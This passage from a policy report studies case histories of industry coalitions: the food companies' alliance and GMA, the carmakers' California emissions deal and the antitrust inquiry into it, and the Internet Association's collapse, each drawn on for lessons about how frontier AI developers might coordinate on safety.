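From the start, the alliance wanted GMO labeling to cover highly refined ingredients, such as corn syrup and soybean oil, which may contain no detectable trace of the modified crop. Congress had ordered national disclosure in 2016, but USDA's draft rule left open whether companies would have to label these ingredients. Most American corn and soy is genetically modified, so the decision would determine how much food the rule covered. FoodNavigator-USA's *Hershey, Unilever* (2018) reports that Unilever had made the same case on its own, arguing that shoppers cared about how a crop was grown, not whether a laboratory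 could detect the modification.

GMA asked for the same thing. It told USDA that leaving out refined ingredients would cut the number of products carrying a disclosure by about 78%, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. The comment period closed on 3 July 2018, according to National Law Review's *Final Comments on USDA's BE Labeling Rule Debate Ingredient Disclosure* (2018), so GMA had adopted the departing companies' position at least nine days before they launched their alliance.

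Both lost when USDA's *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018), released on 21 December, did not require disclosure for refined ingredients with no detectable modified genetic material. The alliance was one of a great many commenters, since USDA had received more than 112,000 responses to its first set of questions alone.

On nutrition, the alliance urged the FDA to speed up the new panels and backed a federal plan to reduce salt in packaged food in stages, which much of the industry had long resisted. In March 2019 it published a framework for national dietary guidance. On farm policy, it lobbied for simpler applications to a popular conservation programme. These requests were specific, but other groups were making similar ones, and no change in policy text clearly resulted from the alliance's lobbying.

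The alliance's four companies jointly asked the EPA to keep the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's limits on carbon from power plants, but the EPA repealed it in 2019. On 10 April 2019, the alliance called for an "ambitious carbon pricing system". The Environmental Defense Fund and the World Resources Institute, two environmental groups that had helped found the climate partnership, welcomed the announcement.

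The Sustainable Food Policy Alliance's *Climate Policy Principles* called for a carbon price that was transparent, fair to vulnerable communities and good for American competitiveness. It did not specify how high the price should be, or whether it should be a tax or a trading system. Agri-Pulse's *SFPA seeks certainty on carbon pricing* notes that the document ran to less than two pages. The climate partnership had needed two years to turn similar principles into numbers that Congress could use. There is no sign that the food companies tried to do the same, and Congress has not passed a carbon price.

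The alliance's best claim to success is the Inflation Reduction Act. In April 2022 the alliance signed a joint letter asking for renewable energy tax credits, and in August it supported the Act, which included them. But President Biden and much of his party had wanted such credits since before he took office, so the letter is unlikely to have been decisive.

### What changed at the association

GMA's spokesman, Roger Lowe, told NPR in the article KPBS carried that the departures had sped up a "reinvention" GMA had begun earlier in 2017. A new chief executive, Geoff Freeman, took over in August 2018, and in January 2020 GMA became the Consumer Brands Association. It now represented makers of all household goods, including soap and cosmetics. Food Processing's *CBA Gets Campbell Back as It Tries to Rebuild* (2021) reports that Freeman moved the association away from nutrition and food safety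 and towards subjects most members agreed on, such as supply chains.

The departures therefore probably changed GMA more than the alliance changed policy. The evidence is not conclusive, because GMA's reversal on GMO labels has another explanation. Once Congress had required disclosure, GMA had little to gain from resisting it, and a rule with obvious gaps could have made the industry look evasive. But GMA replaced its leader, name and agenda within about two years of losing these members, and its spokesman linked the pace of change to their departure.

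The change gave the departing companies only part of what they said they wanted. The association mostly stopped fighting about nutrition labels, but a company like Mars would benefit more from an association that lobbied for the labels. The association's membership also became broader, so food companies now share it with detergent makers.

The new approach brought members back. Campbell returned in February 2021, Danone's North American head was on the board by 2022, and Tyson rejoined in early 2025, according to Food Processing's *Tyson Rejoins Consumer Brands Assn. After an Eight-Year Absence* (2025). By March 2026, the Consumer Brands Association's *Membership List* also included Nestlé and Kraft Heinz, but not Mars, Unilever, Hershey or Cargill. Association Insight's *Consumer Brands Association* puts the association's 2024 dues at $15.4 million, more than in 2018 but less than the estimated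 $20 million in 2017.

### The alliance on the five questions

The alliance took positions on specific bills and regulations, which the Forum will not do. Besides the Clean Power Plan, it supported the EPA's proposed power plant limits in 2023 and the Growing Climate Solutions Act, a bill on voluntary carbon markets. Having only four members with similar brands made this easier.

Most of these positions place little burden on the members. In 2018 Marion Nestle told the Los Angeles Times that the four deserved credit for "going after the low-hanging fruit first", but she wanted to know what they would say about compulsory nutrition labels on the front of packets, or limits on bottling water from national forests. The alliance's later position on deforestation partly supports her doubts. LobbyMap's *Sustainable Food Policy Alliance*, from a think tank that monitors corporate climate lobbying,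 finds the alliance supportive on renewable energy but less so on deforestation. In December 2022 the alliance told USDA that timelines for removing deforestation from supply chains should be "realistic". Deforestation rules would bind the members' own suppliers, unlike power plant rules, which mainly bind electricity companies.

Antitrust law does not seem to have been a problem for the alliance. It asked agencies to set rules on salt and labels, and petitioning immunity protects such requests. An agreement among the four members to change their recipes would have carried more risk.

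All four founders had left the broad association before they launched the alliance, so at first they were not funding both sides of an argument. Danone and Nestlé now belong to both bodies, and the head of Nestlé's American business sits on the association's executive committee. Belonging to both is less awkward than it would have been in 2017, because the association avoids many of the subjects the alliance was formed to speak about.

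Frontier developers would have less power to change an association by leaving it. Suppose TechNet has 100 members and its highest dues are four times its lowest, the typical ratio Egerod and colleagues found. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic pay the top rate and everyone else pays the bottom one, the three supply about 11% of the dues. GMA lost about 28% in the first year alone. The developers' departure could still embarrass TechNet whenever it claimed to speak for the AI industry, but TechNet could afford to lose their dues.

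## Four carmakers' emissions agreement with California

In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to emissions limits stricter than the planned federal rule. Unlike the food companies, they did not leave their trade associations or found a new body. The Justice Department soon opened an inquiry into whether the four had violated antitrust law by agreeing to sell cleaner cars. Frontier developers could face the same accusation if they agree on safety limits.

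### What the four agreed

The Clean Air Act lets California set its own emissions standards for cars, and 13 other states were following them in 2019. President Obama's administration had intended new cars to average about 51 miles per gallon by the 2025 model year. CSP Daily News' *Automakers and California Make an Emissions Deal* reports that the Trump administration wanted to freeze the average at about 37. California planned to keep its stricter rules, so carmakers expected to face two sets of standards. In June 2019, 17 of them asked the White House and California to agree on one.

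California announced its compromise with the four carmakers on 25 July. According to the California Air Resources Board's *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*, greenhouse gas emissions from their new cars would fall by 3.7% a year over five years, instead of 4.7% a year over four. Compounded, these rates give nearly the same total cut, 17.2% over five years and 17.5% over four.

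| Standard | Yearly improvement | Final model year | Approximate average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama-era rule | 4.7% | 2025 | 51 mpg |
| California framework | 3.7% | 2026 | 51 mpg |
| Planned federal freeze | None | 2026 | 37 mpg |
| Final federal rule (March 2020) | 1.5% | 2026 | 40 mpg |

The agreement also made it easier for the companies to comply. California would give them extra credit for selling electric cars and for features such as better aerodynamics, and would stop counting the emissions from generating electricity for electric cars. In return, the companies would meet the standard in every state and would not challenge California's authority. The four made about 30% of US car sales, according to *California Strikes Deal with Four Automakers* (Cooke, 2019), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists.

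The companies said the deal would let them satisfy state and federal rules with "a single national fleet", according to a joint statement quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Four major car companies have joined California in tightening emissions* (2019). Carmakers plan their models years ahead, and building one version for Los Angeles and another for Houston would be expensive. Frontier developers have a similar reason to want one set of rules, since they usually release the same model everywhere.

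An EPA spokesman called the framework a "PR stunt" and said it would not affect federal regulation, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

### The carmakers on the other side

In September 2019 the Trump administration decided that California could no longer set its own emissions standards. On 28 October General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler, with several others, asked to join a lawsuit on the government's side. They argued for one national standard set by the federal government, which amounts to federal preemption. Whitehouse (2020), a Democratic senator, cited reports that a senior Trump adviser had summoned the three companies to the White House and pressed them to follow the federal standard.

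General Motors stopped backing the administration and withdrew from the case in November 2020, three weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election. Toyota and Fiat Chrysler's new parent company followed in February 2021, the month after he took office.

The main broad association, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, had members on both sides. According to Courthouse News, it treated the California deal as proof that the Obama-era standards should be replaced. It said it looked forward to one national standard and that carmakers "continue to seek an optimal pathway forward". Honda was in a more awkward position because its own association, Global Automakers, joined General Motors and Toyota in court. Honda said it was not helping to pay for the legal work.

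### An agreement to sell fewer dirty cars

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division began looking at the framework within a week. At a meeting on 30 July, officials discussed the idea that the carmakers "would voluntarily restrict output" to meet California's target, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Preliminary Review of Allegations Concerning the Antitrust Division’s Handling of the Automakers* (2024).

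The argument that a promise of cleaner cars limits output has some logic. An emissions standard applies to the average of all the vehicles a company sells, so a company that sells many large pickups must sell fewer of them, make them cleaner or sell more small cars to offset them. If it acts alone, it risks losing pickup buyers to a rival. That risk is smaller when its rivals have promised to meet the same average, and all of them can then charge more for the pickups they still sell.

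In a draft memo finished on 6 August, two of the division's career lawyers wrote that the agreement might have gone "too far" to be a legitimate industry standard. The 8 August version included the caveats that no precedent directly applied and that a judge might allow the agreement because of its good purpose.

The lawyer who supervised the memo told the Inspector General that antitrust specialists disagree about what the government must prove. Some think it must show an effect on prices or output, while others think an agreement between competitors on product design can be enough. The second view would put frontier developers at greater legal risk, because a shared rule on how to train or safeguard a model is an agreement on product design.

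The memo also expressed doubt about the carmakers' possible defences, including petitioning immunity and the state-action doctrine, which protects conduct that would otherwise break antitrust law if a state has adopted it as its own policy. The lawyers who took over the case disagreed, and wrote in September that the companies had a "powerful" petitioning defence.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) later explained its suspicion in a letter to Senator Whitehouse. The four companies had signed a single document, in one signature block, with the words "we all agree". The department wanted to know whether the carmakers had made a deal with each other, and said that California's participation would not by itself excuse one. It did not object to a separate deal between one carmaker and California.

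The division opened its preliminary investigation on 22 August 2019 and wrote to the four companies on 28 August. The inquiry became public on 6 September, when Ford and Honda confirmed to Fortune (2019) that they had received letters. The same day, the EPA and the Transportation Department warned California that the deal appeared to violate federal environmental law.

The companies' lawyers told the division that each had dealt with California separately. The division then sent each company a subpoena asking only whether it had made an agreement with the others. By 8 November all four had sworn that they had not. The division formally closed the case in January 2020 and told the companies on 7 February that it would take no action (Shepardson, 2020, *U.S. ends antitrust probe of four automakers over California emissions deal*).

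### Was the inquiry political?

President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter on 21 August 2019, writing that Henry Ford would be "very disappointed" in executives who would not fight California's regulators. The Justice Department's antitrust division opened its investigation the next day.

John Elias, a career lawyer in the division, testified about this under subpoena to a House committee on 24 June 2020. In *Testimony of John W. Elias* (2020), he said that political appointees had ordered staff to open the case the same day, even though the enforcement lawyers asked for more time. He also said that the case continued after the carmakers' sworn answers had undercut it. Staff had to examine California's decision to buy state vehicles only from companies that met its standards, although the state bought fewer than 2,700 a year. Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2020) quotes his view that the investigation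 "did not appear to be in good faith".

The department said it "strongly disagrees", according to Nixon Peabody (2020). The National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Chief Refutes Whistleblower's Testimony Accusing AG Barr of Bias* (2020) reports that Makan Delrahim, who ran the division, rejected the testimony in a letter to the committee's leaders on 1 July. The next day Whitehouse asked the department's Inspector General to investigate.

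The Inspector General published his findings in July 2024 and mostly sided with Delrahim. The division had started its research three weeks before the tweets, and career lawyers had already written that the agreement might be illegal. Delrahim had been travelling for most of August and returned on the afternoon of the tweets, which could explain the rush the next day. The Inspector General found no contact between the division and the White House about the case.

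But he also found that other officials saw the inquiry as a weapon. Notes from a 2 August meeting record the deputy attorney general asking whether the government could "allege autos are making agreements in restraint of trade". He was discussing the department's litigation over California's emissions rules, not an antitrust case. On 15 August a senior official in the environment division complained that people wanted to "stick a finger in the eye of the President" and asked the antitrust staff if they could send subpoenas soon. A senior antitrust official was offended and objected the same day.

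The environment official later declined to be interviewed, and the Inspector General cannot compel former employees to testify. He concluded that he had too little evidence of improper influence to justify a fuller review, which is weaker than a finding that there was none. The division probably had a real legal question, and other officials were probably glad it did.

The motive for the inquiry hardly matters to a company deciding whether to join a coalition. The inquiry had a respectable legal basis, but it also suited a president who was angry with the carmakers, and a company could not have ruled out either motive from the letter it received. Frontier developers have as much reason to worry about such an inquiry as the carmakers did, since the current administration has already accused some of them of using safety to protect their profits.

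### Signing one by one

The July 2019 framework was an outline, and the final contracts followed in August 2020. CalMatters (2020) reports that they cover the 2021 to 2026 model years. The California Air Resources Board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars* calls them "individual bilateral agreements" and lists the original four companies, BMW, Ford, Honda and Volkswagen, as well as Volvo, which joined after the first announcement. Each contract has a confidential appendix with that company's commitments on electric cars.

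This form of agreement addresses the Justice Department's objection almost exactly, because each carmaker makes its promise to California rather than to the other carmakers. If Honda later backed out, it would have broken no promise to Ford, so Ford would have no claim against it.

The confidential appendices offer further protection. They contain plans for particular models, which California can see for all five companies but the companies cannot see for one another. Competitors should not exchange these details.

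The evidence only partly supports the claim that the inquiry produced this arrangement. In the first announcement, Mary Nichols, who chaired the California board, said the board would "work with individual carmakers" if the White House rejected the deal. The companies also told the department in 2019 that their commitments had been separate from the start. The inquiry did give everyone involved a strong reason to document the commitments as separate.

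Companies that sign separate contracts can still be liable for an antitrust conspiracy. The film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* each dealt with the cinema chain separately, and the Supreme Court still found a conspiracy. A carmaker would be closer to the distributors' position if it told California it would sign only if its rivals did, or if it settled the terms with other carmakers before each presented them to the state separately.

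Like the carmakers, frontier developers could each sign a separate contract with California, or with the Commerce Department's testing centre, promising for example to let outsiders test a model 30 days before release. The contracts could be identical without the developers having any obligations to one another. But no developer could be sure its rivals would keep their promises, which is the assurance that Amodei and others want from a coordinated slowdown. A public agency could provide some of that assurance by announcing which developers had signed and which had complied.

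The White House Accord of September 2026 looks more like the carmakers' first document, since six companies signed the same text. Their promise to hire auditors restricts output much less than a limit on emissions or capability would. The president who sponsored the agreement is unlikely to want it investigated, though his successor might.

### When carmakers did hold technology back

Carmakers had earlier been accused of a much worse agreement than one to sell cleaner cars. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for "hindering and delaying" pollution controls since as early as 1953, Time reported. The government claimed that the companies had agreed not to compete in developing or installing the equipment, or in buying patents for it from outsiders. Under such an agreement, no company would have to spend money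 on cleaner exhaust just because a rival had.

The companies settled without admitting anything. A grand jury had spent 18 months on the case and returned no indictment, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California wrote in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). States and cities objected to the settlement because they wanted an admission they could use in their own claims for damages. The court approved it anyway, and it took effect on 29 October 1969.

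The settlement in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* also barred the companies from sharing confidential information on emissions technology and from conspiring to present "a united front" to regulators on safety and emissions standards (summarised in Curtis 1982). In 1981 the Justice Department and the companies tried to let these restrictions lapse, but the judge stopped them because the department had not given the required public explanation.

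The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California replaced the earlier order with its *Modified Final Judgment* (November 1982), which still banned agreements to delay pollution controls but expressly allowed the companies to file joint statements on emissions rules. The judgment expired after five years.

For about 13 years, the largest American carmakers were restricted in speaking jointly to regulators about emissions, although joint petitioning is normally among the legally safest things competitors can do. They had accepted the restriction to end a case about their private conduct. A frontier coalition that combined lobbying with private agreements on releases could lose its freedom to lobby jointly in the same way. That possibility is a stronger legal reason to keep the two activities in separate bodies than any risk from lobbying itself.

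The European Commission's case concerned diesel cars. Selective catalytic reduction cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, that helps turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue can remove more nitrogen oxides, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) dates the coordination from June 2009 to October 2014 and says it could restrict competition over cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Without the agreement, a company that fitted a bigger tank might have advertised a cleaner car, and its rivals would have had to respond.

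The European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million on 8 July 2021, a total of €875,189,000, according to DieselNet's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology* (2021). Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The law firm Ashurst notes that this was the first cartel decision based only on limiting technical development, without any price-fixing, and that the Commission cut the fines by 20% because the theory was new. BMW settled but maintained that the talks had not influenced its products, according to the BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* (2021).

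Delrahim cited the diesel case to show that his own concerns had been reasonable, and BMW and Volkswagen were involved in both agreements. But the diesel agreement limited how clean a car would be. The American companies in the 1969 case had allegedly made a similar agreement, that none of them would move ahead of the rest. The California framework set only a minimum standard, so Ford could have exceeded it by as much as it liked and won customers by doing so.

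The Commission's competition department drew a similar distinction when it listed joint conduct by the German carmakers that it saw no reason to pursue. The carmakers had jointly written minimum quality requirements for some parts, which the department accepted partly because each company could still demand more. It also accepted their preparing a common position on future emissions laws, so long as they used it only to influence legislation and not to coordinate what they sold.

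The distinction between a floor and a ceiling is harder to apply to AI than to car emissions. A shared minimum for safety testing is a floor, because any developer can test more. A shared limit on capability also sets a floor for safety, but it puts a ceiling on what customers can buy. If companies privately adopted OpenAI's proposal to cap capability until a developer proves its safeguards, their agreement would therefore resemble the diesel agreement in form, though its purpose would be nearly the opposite. The Justice Department's memo shows that even a floor can raise antitrust concerns, since a minimum standard for cleanliness also limits sales of dirtier cars.

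### Is a mild ending typical?

The antitrust inquiry into the four carmakers ended after about five months, with one question asked. Two other alliances collapsed under antitrust pressure before any court ruled on whether they had broken the law.

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance began in July 2021 with support from the United Nations. Its members, eventually about 30 insurers, promised to bring the emissions linked to their insurance business to net zero by 2050. Munich Re left in March 2023, saying that working collectively exposed it to serious antitrust risk, and Zurich and Hannover Re left in April. On 15 May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members demanding information. AXA, Allianz, Swiss Re and Lloyd's of London left within two weeks. The United Nations closed the alliance in April 2024 and replaced it with a looser forum.

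The Global Alliance for Responsible Media ended faster. The World Federation of Advertisers set it up in 2019 to write common definitions of harmful online content, so that companies could avoid advertising beside it. In July 2024 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee accused the alliance of organising boycotts. On 6 August Elon Musk's company X sued the federation and several advertisers, including Mars and Unilever. Two days later the federation announced that it was closing the alliance, which had only a couple of staff. It said the accusations had drained the alliance's money, and it denied doing anything wrong.

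An inquiry can also do damage even when it ends without action. Elias's testimony describes the division's review of a merger between two cannabis companies, MedMen and PharmaCann. The companies handed over 1.3 million documents, and the division closed the case in September 2019 without objecting. The merger collapsed anyway, and MedMen blamed delays in regulatory approval.

The carmakers were in a stronger position than the insurers. They could answer no under oath to the government's question. They also wanted the deal because it gave them predictable rules in a market where 14 states might enforce a stricter standard. An insurer could pursue its own climate targets just as well outside the alliance, so it had little reason to stay once membership looked burdensome. The insurers had also made their commitments as members of a common body, and such commitments are harder to describe as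 separate decisions.

The Justice Department can close its own case, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue separately. The subscribers' case against the four AI companies is private, so an administration friendly to the companies could not withdraw it.

These episodes are too few to give a reliable rate of survival, but they suggest that the carmakers' experience is a poor guide to what would happen to a body such as SAFA, which would set common standards for competitors, probably with few staff and no government supervisor. A coalition that only lobbied would be at less risk, because the insurers' and advertisers' alliances got into trouble over their members' conduct in the market rather than over lobbying.

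### The carmakers and the five questions

The four carmakers took a more precise position on a specific rule than most associations do. They accepted emissions cuts of 3.7% a year and publicly backed that rate as a model for the whole country. They had no organisation, staff or budget for this, so the framework shows that a few competitors can take a joint position once, but not that they could do so repeatedly.

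The president attacked the four carmakers, the Justice Department investigated them, and in March 2020 the government finished a federal rule that demanded much less than their agreement with California. All four still signed final contracts five months later. They may have done so partly to protect themselves, because if California won in court, a company without a contract would have to meet the state's original, tougher schedule.

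The carmakers' legal risk depended on the form of their agreement. The joint document of 2019 carried enough legal risk to justify some questions, while the separate contracts of 2020 were much safer. Petitioning immunity would have covered a joint request for a stricter federal rule, but it was less certain to cover a promise to sell only certain cars.

The four companies stayed in their broad associations, which merged in January 2020, so all four then belonged to the same lobby group as General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler. Honda refused to fund its association's court case. That is a useful middle course that a frontier developer could copy, although an association can easily move money around within its budget.

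The framework directly affected about 30% of new cars, whatever the federal government did. Its effect on federal policy is harder to judge. The Trump administration replaced its planned freeze with increases of 1.5% a year, far below the framework. In August 2021 President Biden's EPA proposed national standards that started at roughly the framework's level in the 2023 model year and then became stricter. Biden would have tightened the rules anyway, but the framework gave his officials a starting point that five carmakers had already accepted in writing.

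## The Internet Association

The Internet Association was a permanent organisation, unlike the four carmakers' coalition. It lobbied for internet companies for nine years with its own staff and hired lobbyists. Google, Facebook, Amazon and 11 others launched it in September 2012 because they wanted a voice separate from the older technology associations. It could represent its members while they faced the same opponents, but it struggled when Congress turned its attention to the largest ones. Its board voted on 15 December 2021 to close it, a month after news broke that Microsoft and Uber were leaving.

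### Why internet companies wanted their own association

In early 2012, internet companies and their users defeated two bills against online piracy, the Stop Online Piracy Act and the Protect IP Act, which the film and music industries had backed. Fortune (2012) reported that the bills had frightened Silicon Valley into seeking political power to match the media industry's, and that intellectual property was the Internet Association's main concern.

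The companies already had lobbyists in several associations. Google, for example, belonged to ITI and to the Consumer Electronics Association, which had 2,000 members, according to Washingtonian's *Feeling the Pull*. But web companies and hardware makers often wanted different things from government. Many web companies also sold nothing to federal agencies, so they didn't need an association's help winning contracts. Techdirt's *The Internet Industry's Most High Profile, But Least Successful, Trade Group Dissolves* (2021) adds that people in the industry thought CCIA was too scrappy to match Hollywood's lobbyists and the electronics association was too broad.

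The other founders were AOL, eBay, Expedia, IAC, LinkedIn, Monster Worldwide, Rackspace, Salesforce, TripAdvisor, Yahoo and Zynga. The Next Web's *U.S. Internet giants, including Google, Facebook, Amazon and Yahoo* (2012) noted that Microsoft and Apple were missing from a group that called itself the unified voice of the internet economy. Microsoft joined later.

At its launch, the Internet Association announced three aims: protecting internet freedom, fostering innovation and growth, and empowering users. Hardly any company would object to these aims, so members could not use them to settle a disagreement over a particular bill.

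### Members and money

The association started out close to a narrow coalition and grew into a broad one. When its president, Michael Beckerman, testified to the Senate about the management of internet addresses, his statement listed members including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the fantasy sports company FanDuel. By November 2021 the association's website named 42 members (Williams, 2021, *Microsoft, Uber leaving Internet Association*).

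Its income grew almost ninefold between 2012, when it operated for only part of the year, and 2019. These figures come from the tax returns in ProPublica's *Internet Association*, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2014 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 2016 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| 2018 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| 2019 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
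| 2020 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| 2021 | 9.2 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| 2022 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 |

The Internet Association spent $3.5 million on lobbying and political work in 2020 and $4.8 million in 2021, about two-fifths of its total spending in each year, according to the returns in Siviq's *The Internet Association*. This was a serious lobbying operation, but a small one for companies as large as its members. Axios' *The fractured tech lobby's uphill battles* (2021) compares the association's dues of just over $9 million in 2019 with the $63 million that the cable industry's association collected.

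Each full member could appoint a director, as every member of the Frontier Model Forum can, but associate members could not. The board had 14 voting directors in 2021, so most of the 42 members probably had no seat.

The directors were mostly heads of government relations, and Axios found that congressional staff noticed that more senior people were absent. One aide called the association "a mouthpiece" and said that anyone who wanted to get something done called the companies directly. The climate partnership avoided this problem by involving chief executives, but the Forum may have it too, since its directors mostly do policy work.

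### Net neutrality

The association's members had the most in common in disputes with the companies that carried their data. Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider such as Comcast should treat all lawful traffic alike. Without it, a provider could charge video services for faster delivery, and videos from a service that didn't pay could keep freezing. Few members owned networks that reached people's homes, so nearly all could expect to pay such charges.

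Internet companies had lost badly on net neutrality before. *In the 'net neutrality' battle, tech has a secret weapon* (Newmyer, 2014) recounts that the House rejected it by 269 votes to 152 in 2006, when Google spent less on lobbying than Boston University did. By April 2014 the companies had much better access. The Republican who led the House subcommittee on the industry jokingly bowed to one of the Internet Association's lobbyists as he arrived at its first awards dinner.

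A court had struck down the existing federal rules that year, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was considering new ones that might have allowed paid "fast lanes". Google, Amazon, Facebook and more than a hundred other companies wrote to the FCC to object. Engine Advocacy, which represents start-ups, asked for the stronger remedy of regulating internet providers as utilities, like telephone companies. By mid-May, the Internet Association had not asked for this.

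The largest members had reasons to hesitate. For example, Verizon sold phones that ran Google's software, and in 2010 the two companies negotiated a joint proposal on net neutrality that consumer groups considered a betrayal. An industry lobbyist told Newmyer that nobody wants to anger a provider while negotiating to get a handset onto its network. Even on the association's best issue, members agreed more on the goal than on how hard to fight for it.

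The FCC adopted utility-style rules in February 2015. The association's side won, but the association's own influence is hard to judge because President Obama had publicly asked for these rules and the public had sent the agency about four million comments.

The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017, after a change of president. Fortune (2018) reported that the association announced on 5 January 2018, a day after the agency published the final text of the repeal, that it would join the legal action to restore the rules. A federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal in 2019. The association was able to oppose a specific rule promptly and in public, which the Forum can't do under its own policy, but it couldn't preserve the rules the industry had won.

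The association also lobbied on the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, according to its disclosures in ProPublica's *Lobbying by The Internet Association*. The Act voided clauses that some businesses had put in their contracts to forbid customers from posting bad reviews. This helped every member that published reviews, including Amazon and TripAdvisor, and harmed none of the others. The bill became law, but it met so little resistance in Congress that it might well have passed without the association.

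### Liability for what users post

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. If someone libels a restaurant in an online review, the restaurant can sue the reviewer but generally not the site. The association promoted this law for years, and nearly all its members depended on it in some way.

A bill called FOSTA split them. It removed part of this protection for sites that facilitate sex trafficking or promote prostitution, and critics feared it would push ordinary sites into deleting lawful posts to avoid lawsuits. The industry opposed the bill almost unanimously until the association unexpectedly endorsed it. The bill became law in April 2018.

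Techdirt attributes the reversal to Facebook and Netflix, two large members that did not want this fight. Someone at a smaller member company complained to its writer for most of an hour that the association had betrayed companies like theirs. Two of the association's executives told him that something worse would have passed otherwise. Congressional staff denied this and said they had been close to a much better version.

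Techdirt had campaigned against FOSTA and doesn't name its sources, so its account needs some caution. The executives' defence may also be honest, since lobbyists sometimes have to endorse a bill to get it softened. But a member that would have preferred to fight the bill had still paid dues to an association that endorsed it.

The division grew as Congress considered broader changes. By January 2021 Facebook had signalled that it was open to new privacy rules and modest changes to Section 230. Smaller companies worried that Facebook could afford to comply and they could not. Someone familiar with the association's work told Axios that "Facebook begging to be regulated puts the smaller companies in a bad position." In 2026 David Sacks made a similar complaint about Amodei's plan.

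### Silence on antitrust

Competition policy was harder still, because some members were asking the government to protect them from other members. Yelp had complained for years that Google's search results favoured Google's own local reviews over Yelp's. A position that satisfied Google would have been useless to Yelp, and the association avoided the subject.

Luther Lowe, Yelp's head of public policy, wrote when the association closed that it could have saved itself "by kicking out everyone with a market cap greater than $500 billion". He had suggested this earlier, but its leaders rejected the idea and Yelp left in 2019, according to a Financial Times report in Slashdot's *Big Tech Split Leads To Demise of Internet Association*. Two years earlier, the Financial Services Roundtable had forced out its smaller members instead. Lowe's plan would have been much harder to carry out, because the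 companies he wanted to expel were probably among those that paid the most.

In June 2021 members of the House introduced several antitrust bills aimed mainly at the largest platforms. One of them, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have stopped a platform from favouring its own products over those of businesses that depend on it. A marketplace seller might have welcomed that rule, while Amazon would have had to redesign part of its shop.

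Lobbyists hired by the association did list this bill and four others from the group in their disclosures, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by The Internet Association*. Such disclosures show which bills lobbyists discussed but not which side they took, and a lobbyist may list a bill after doing little more than asking about its progress. The association still had no public position on what had become the main threat to Google, Facebook and Amazon.

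These companies therefore had to defend themselves. Members of Congress now expected to question chief executives such as Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos in person. The companies had less reason to pay for an association that could not help them with their biggest problem.

### The closure

The association was already weak when Microsoft and Uber left. Beckerman had moved to TikTok in February 2020, as had the association's top lobbyist. The association took almost a year to appoint Beckerman's permanent successor, Dane Snowden, who came from the cable lobby.

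Axios' *Scoop* (2021) reported the two departures on 16 November 2021. Microsoft said it periodically reviewed its memberships "to ensure alignment with our policy agenda". The association described the decisions as a matter of time and resources, and said nearly 40 members remained.

Barry Lynn, who runs the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, thought that Microsoft no longer wanted to be associated with Google, Facebook and Amazon. Congress had summoned the heads of those three companies and Apple, but not Microsoft's, to a hostile antitrust hearing in July 2020. Lynn's view is an outsider's, though it fits Microsoft's own statement reasonably well.

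The board gave only a vague reason for closing the association, the industry's "tremendous growth and change". *Internet Association, once a top tech lobby, to fold* (Axios, 2021) cites a source who said that Microsoft's exit had put the association in a financial crisis and that paralysis on major issues had also held it back.

The accounts suggest that overspending made the association vulnerable. Income fell by only 6% in 2021, but spending rose by 30%, leaving a deficit of $2.5 million. Fees for outside lobbyists rose from $1.6 million to $2.5 million. Legal fees rose from $13,381, according to the 2020 return on Siviq, to $581,844, though some of that may have been the cost of closing. The association ended the year with net assets of $1.6 million, enough for about seven weeks at its 2021 rate of spending.

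If all 42 members had paid the same dues, each would have paid about $200,000 in 2021, and losing two would have cost the association 5% of its dues, which it could have survived by making cuts. The crisis therefore suggests that Microsoft paid far more than the average, or that the board expected other members to leave too. The Washington Examiner's *Top tech lobbying firm shuts down in response to financial struggles* reports that the departures pressured the remaining members to contribute more or leave, and each further exit would have increased the bill for those who stayed.

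The association stopped lobbying at the end of December. Its last tax return, for 2022, shows $1.3 million in pay for Snowden and a grant of the remaining $259,894 to a charity that runs after-school programmes, according to Siviq.

The association's members could also lobby on their own or through other groups. Reuters reported that Google spent $9.6 million on its own federal lobbying in 2021, 27% more than in 2020. That was about twice what the association spent on lobbying, and Google spent most of it before the association's board voted to close. Many members also belonged to other associations. Techdirt names CCIA, NetChoice and the new Chamber of Progress among the groups that remained, and Google was paying dues to all three in 2025. A former industry executive had told Axios that technology companies liked having many groups so that they could choose a different one for each issue.

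### The five questions, and how far the case applies to AI

The association took positions on specific bills and rules, including FOSTA and net neutrality, but it could not do so publicly on antitrust because its members wanted opposite things.

The Internet Association did not hold its positions well under pressure. It dropped its opposition to FOSTA when large members lost interest, and the smaller members that wanted to keep fighting could not stop it. Techdirt blames a lack of principles and says groups with firmer ones have done better. Firmer principles might have made the association more predictable, but they would not have reconciled Yelp with Google, and one of the two would probably have left sooner.

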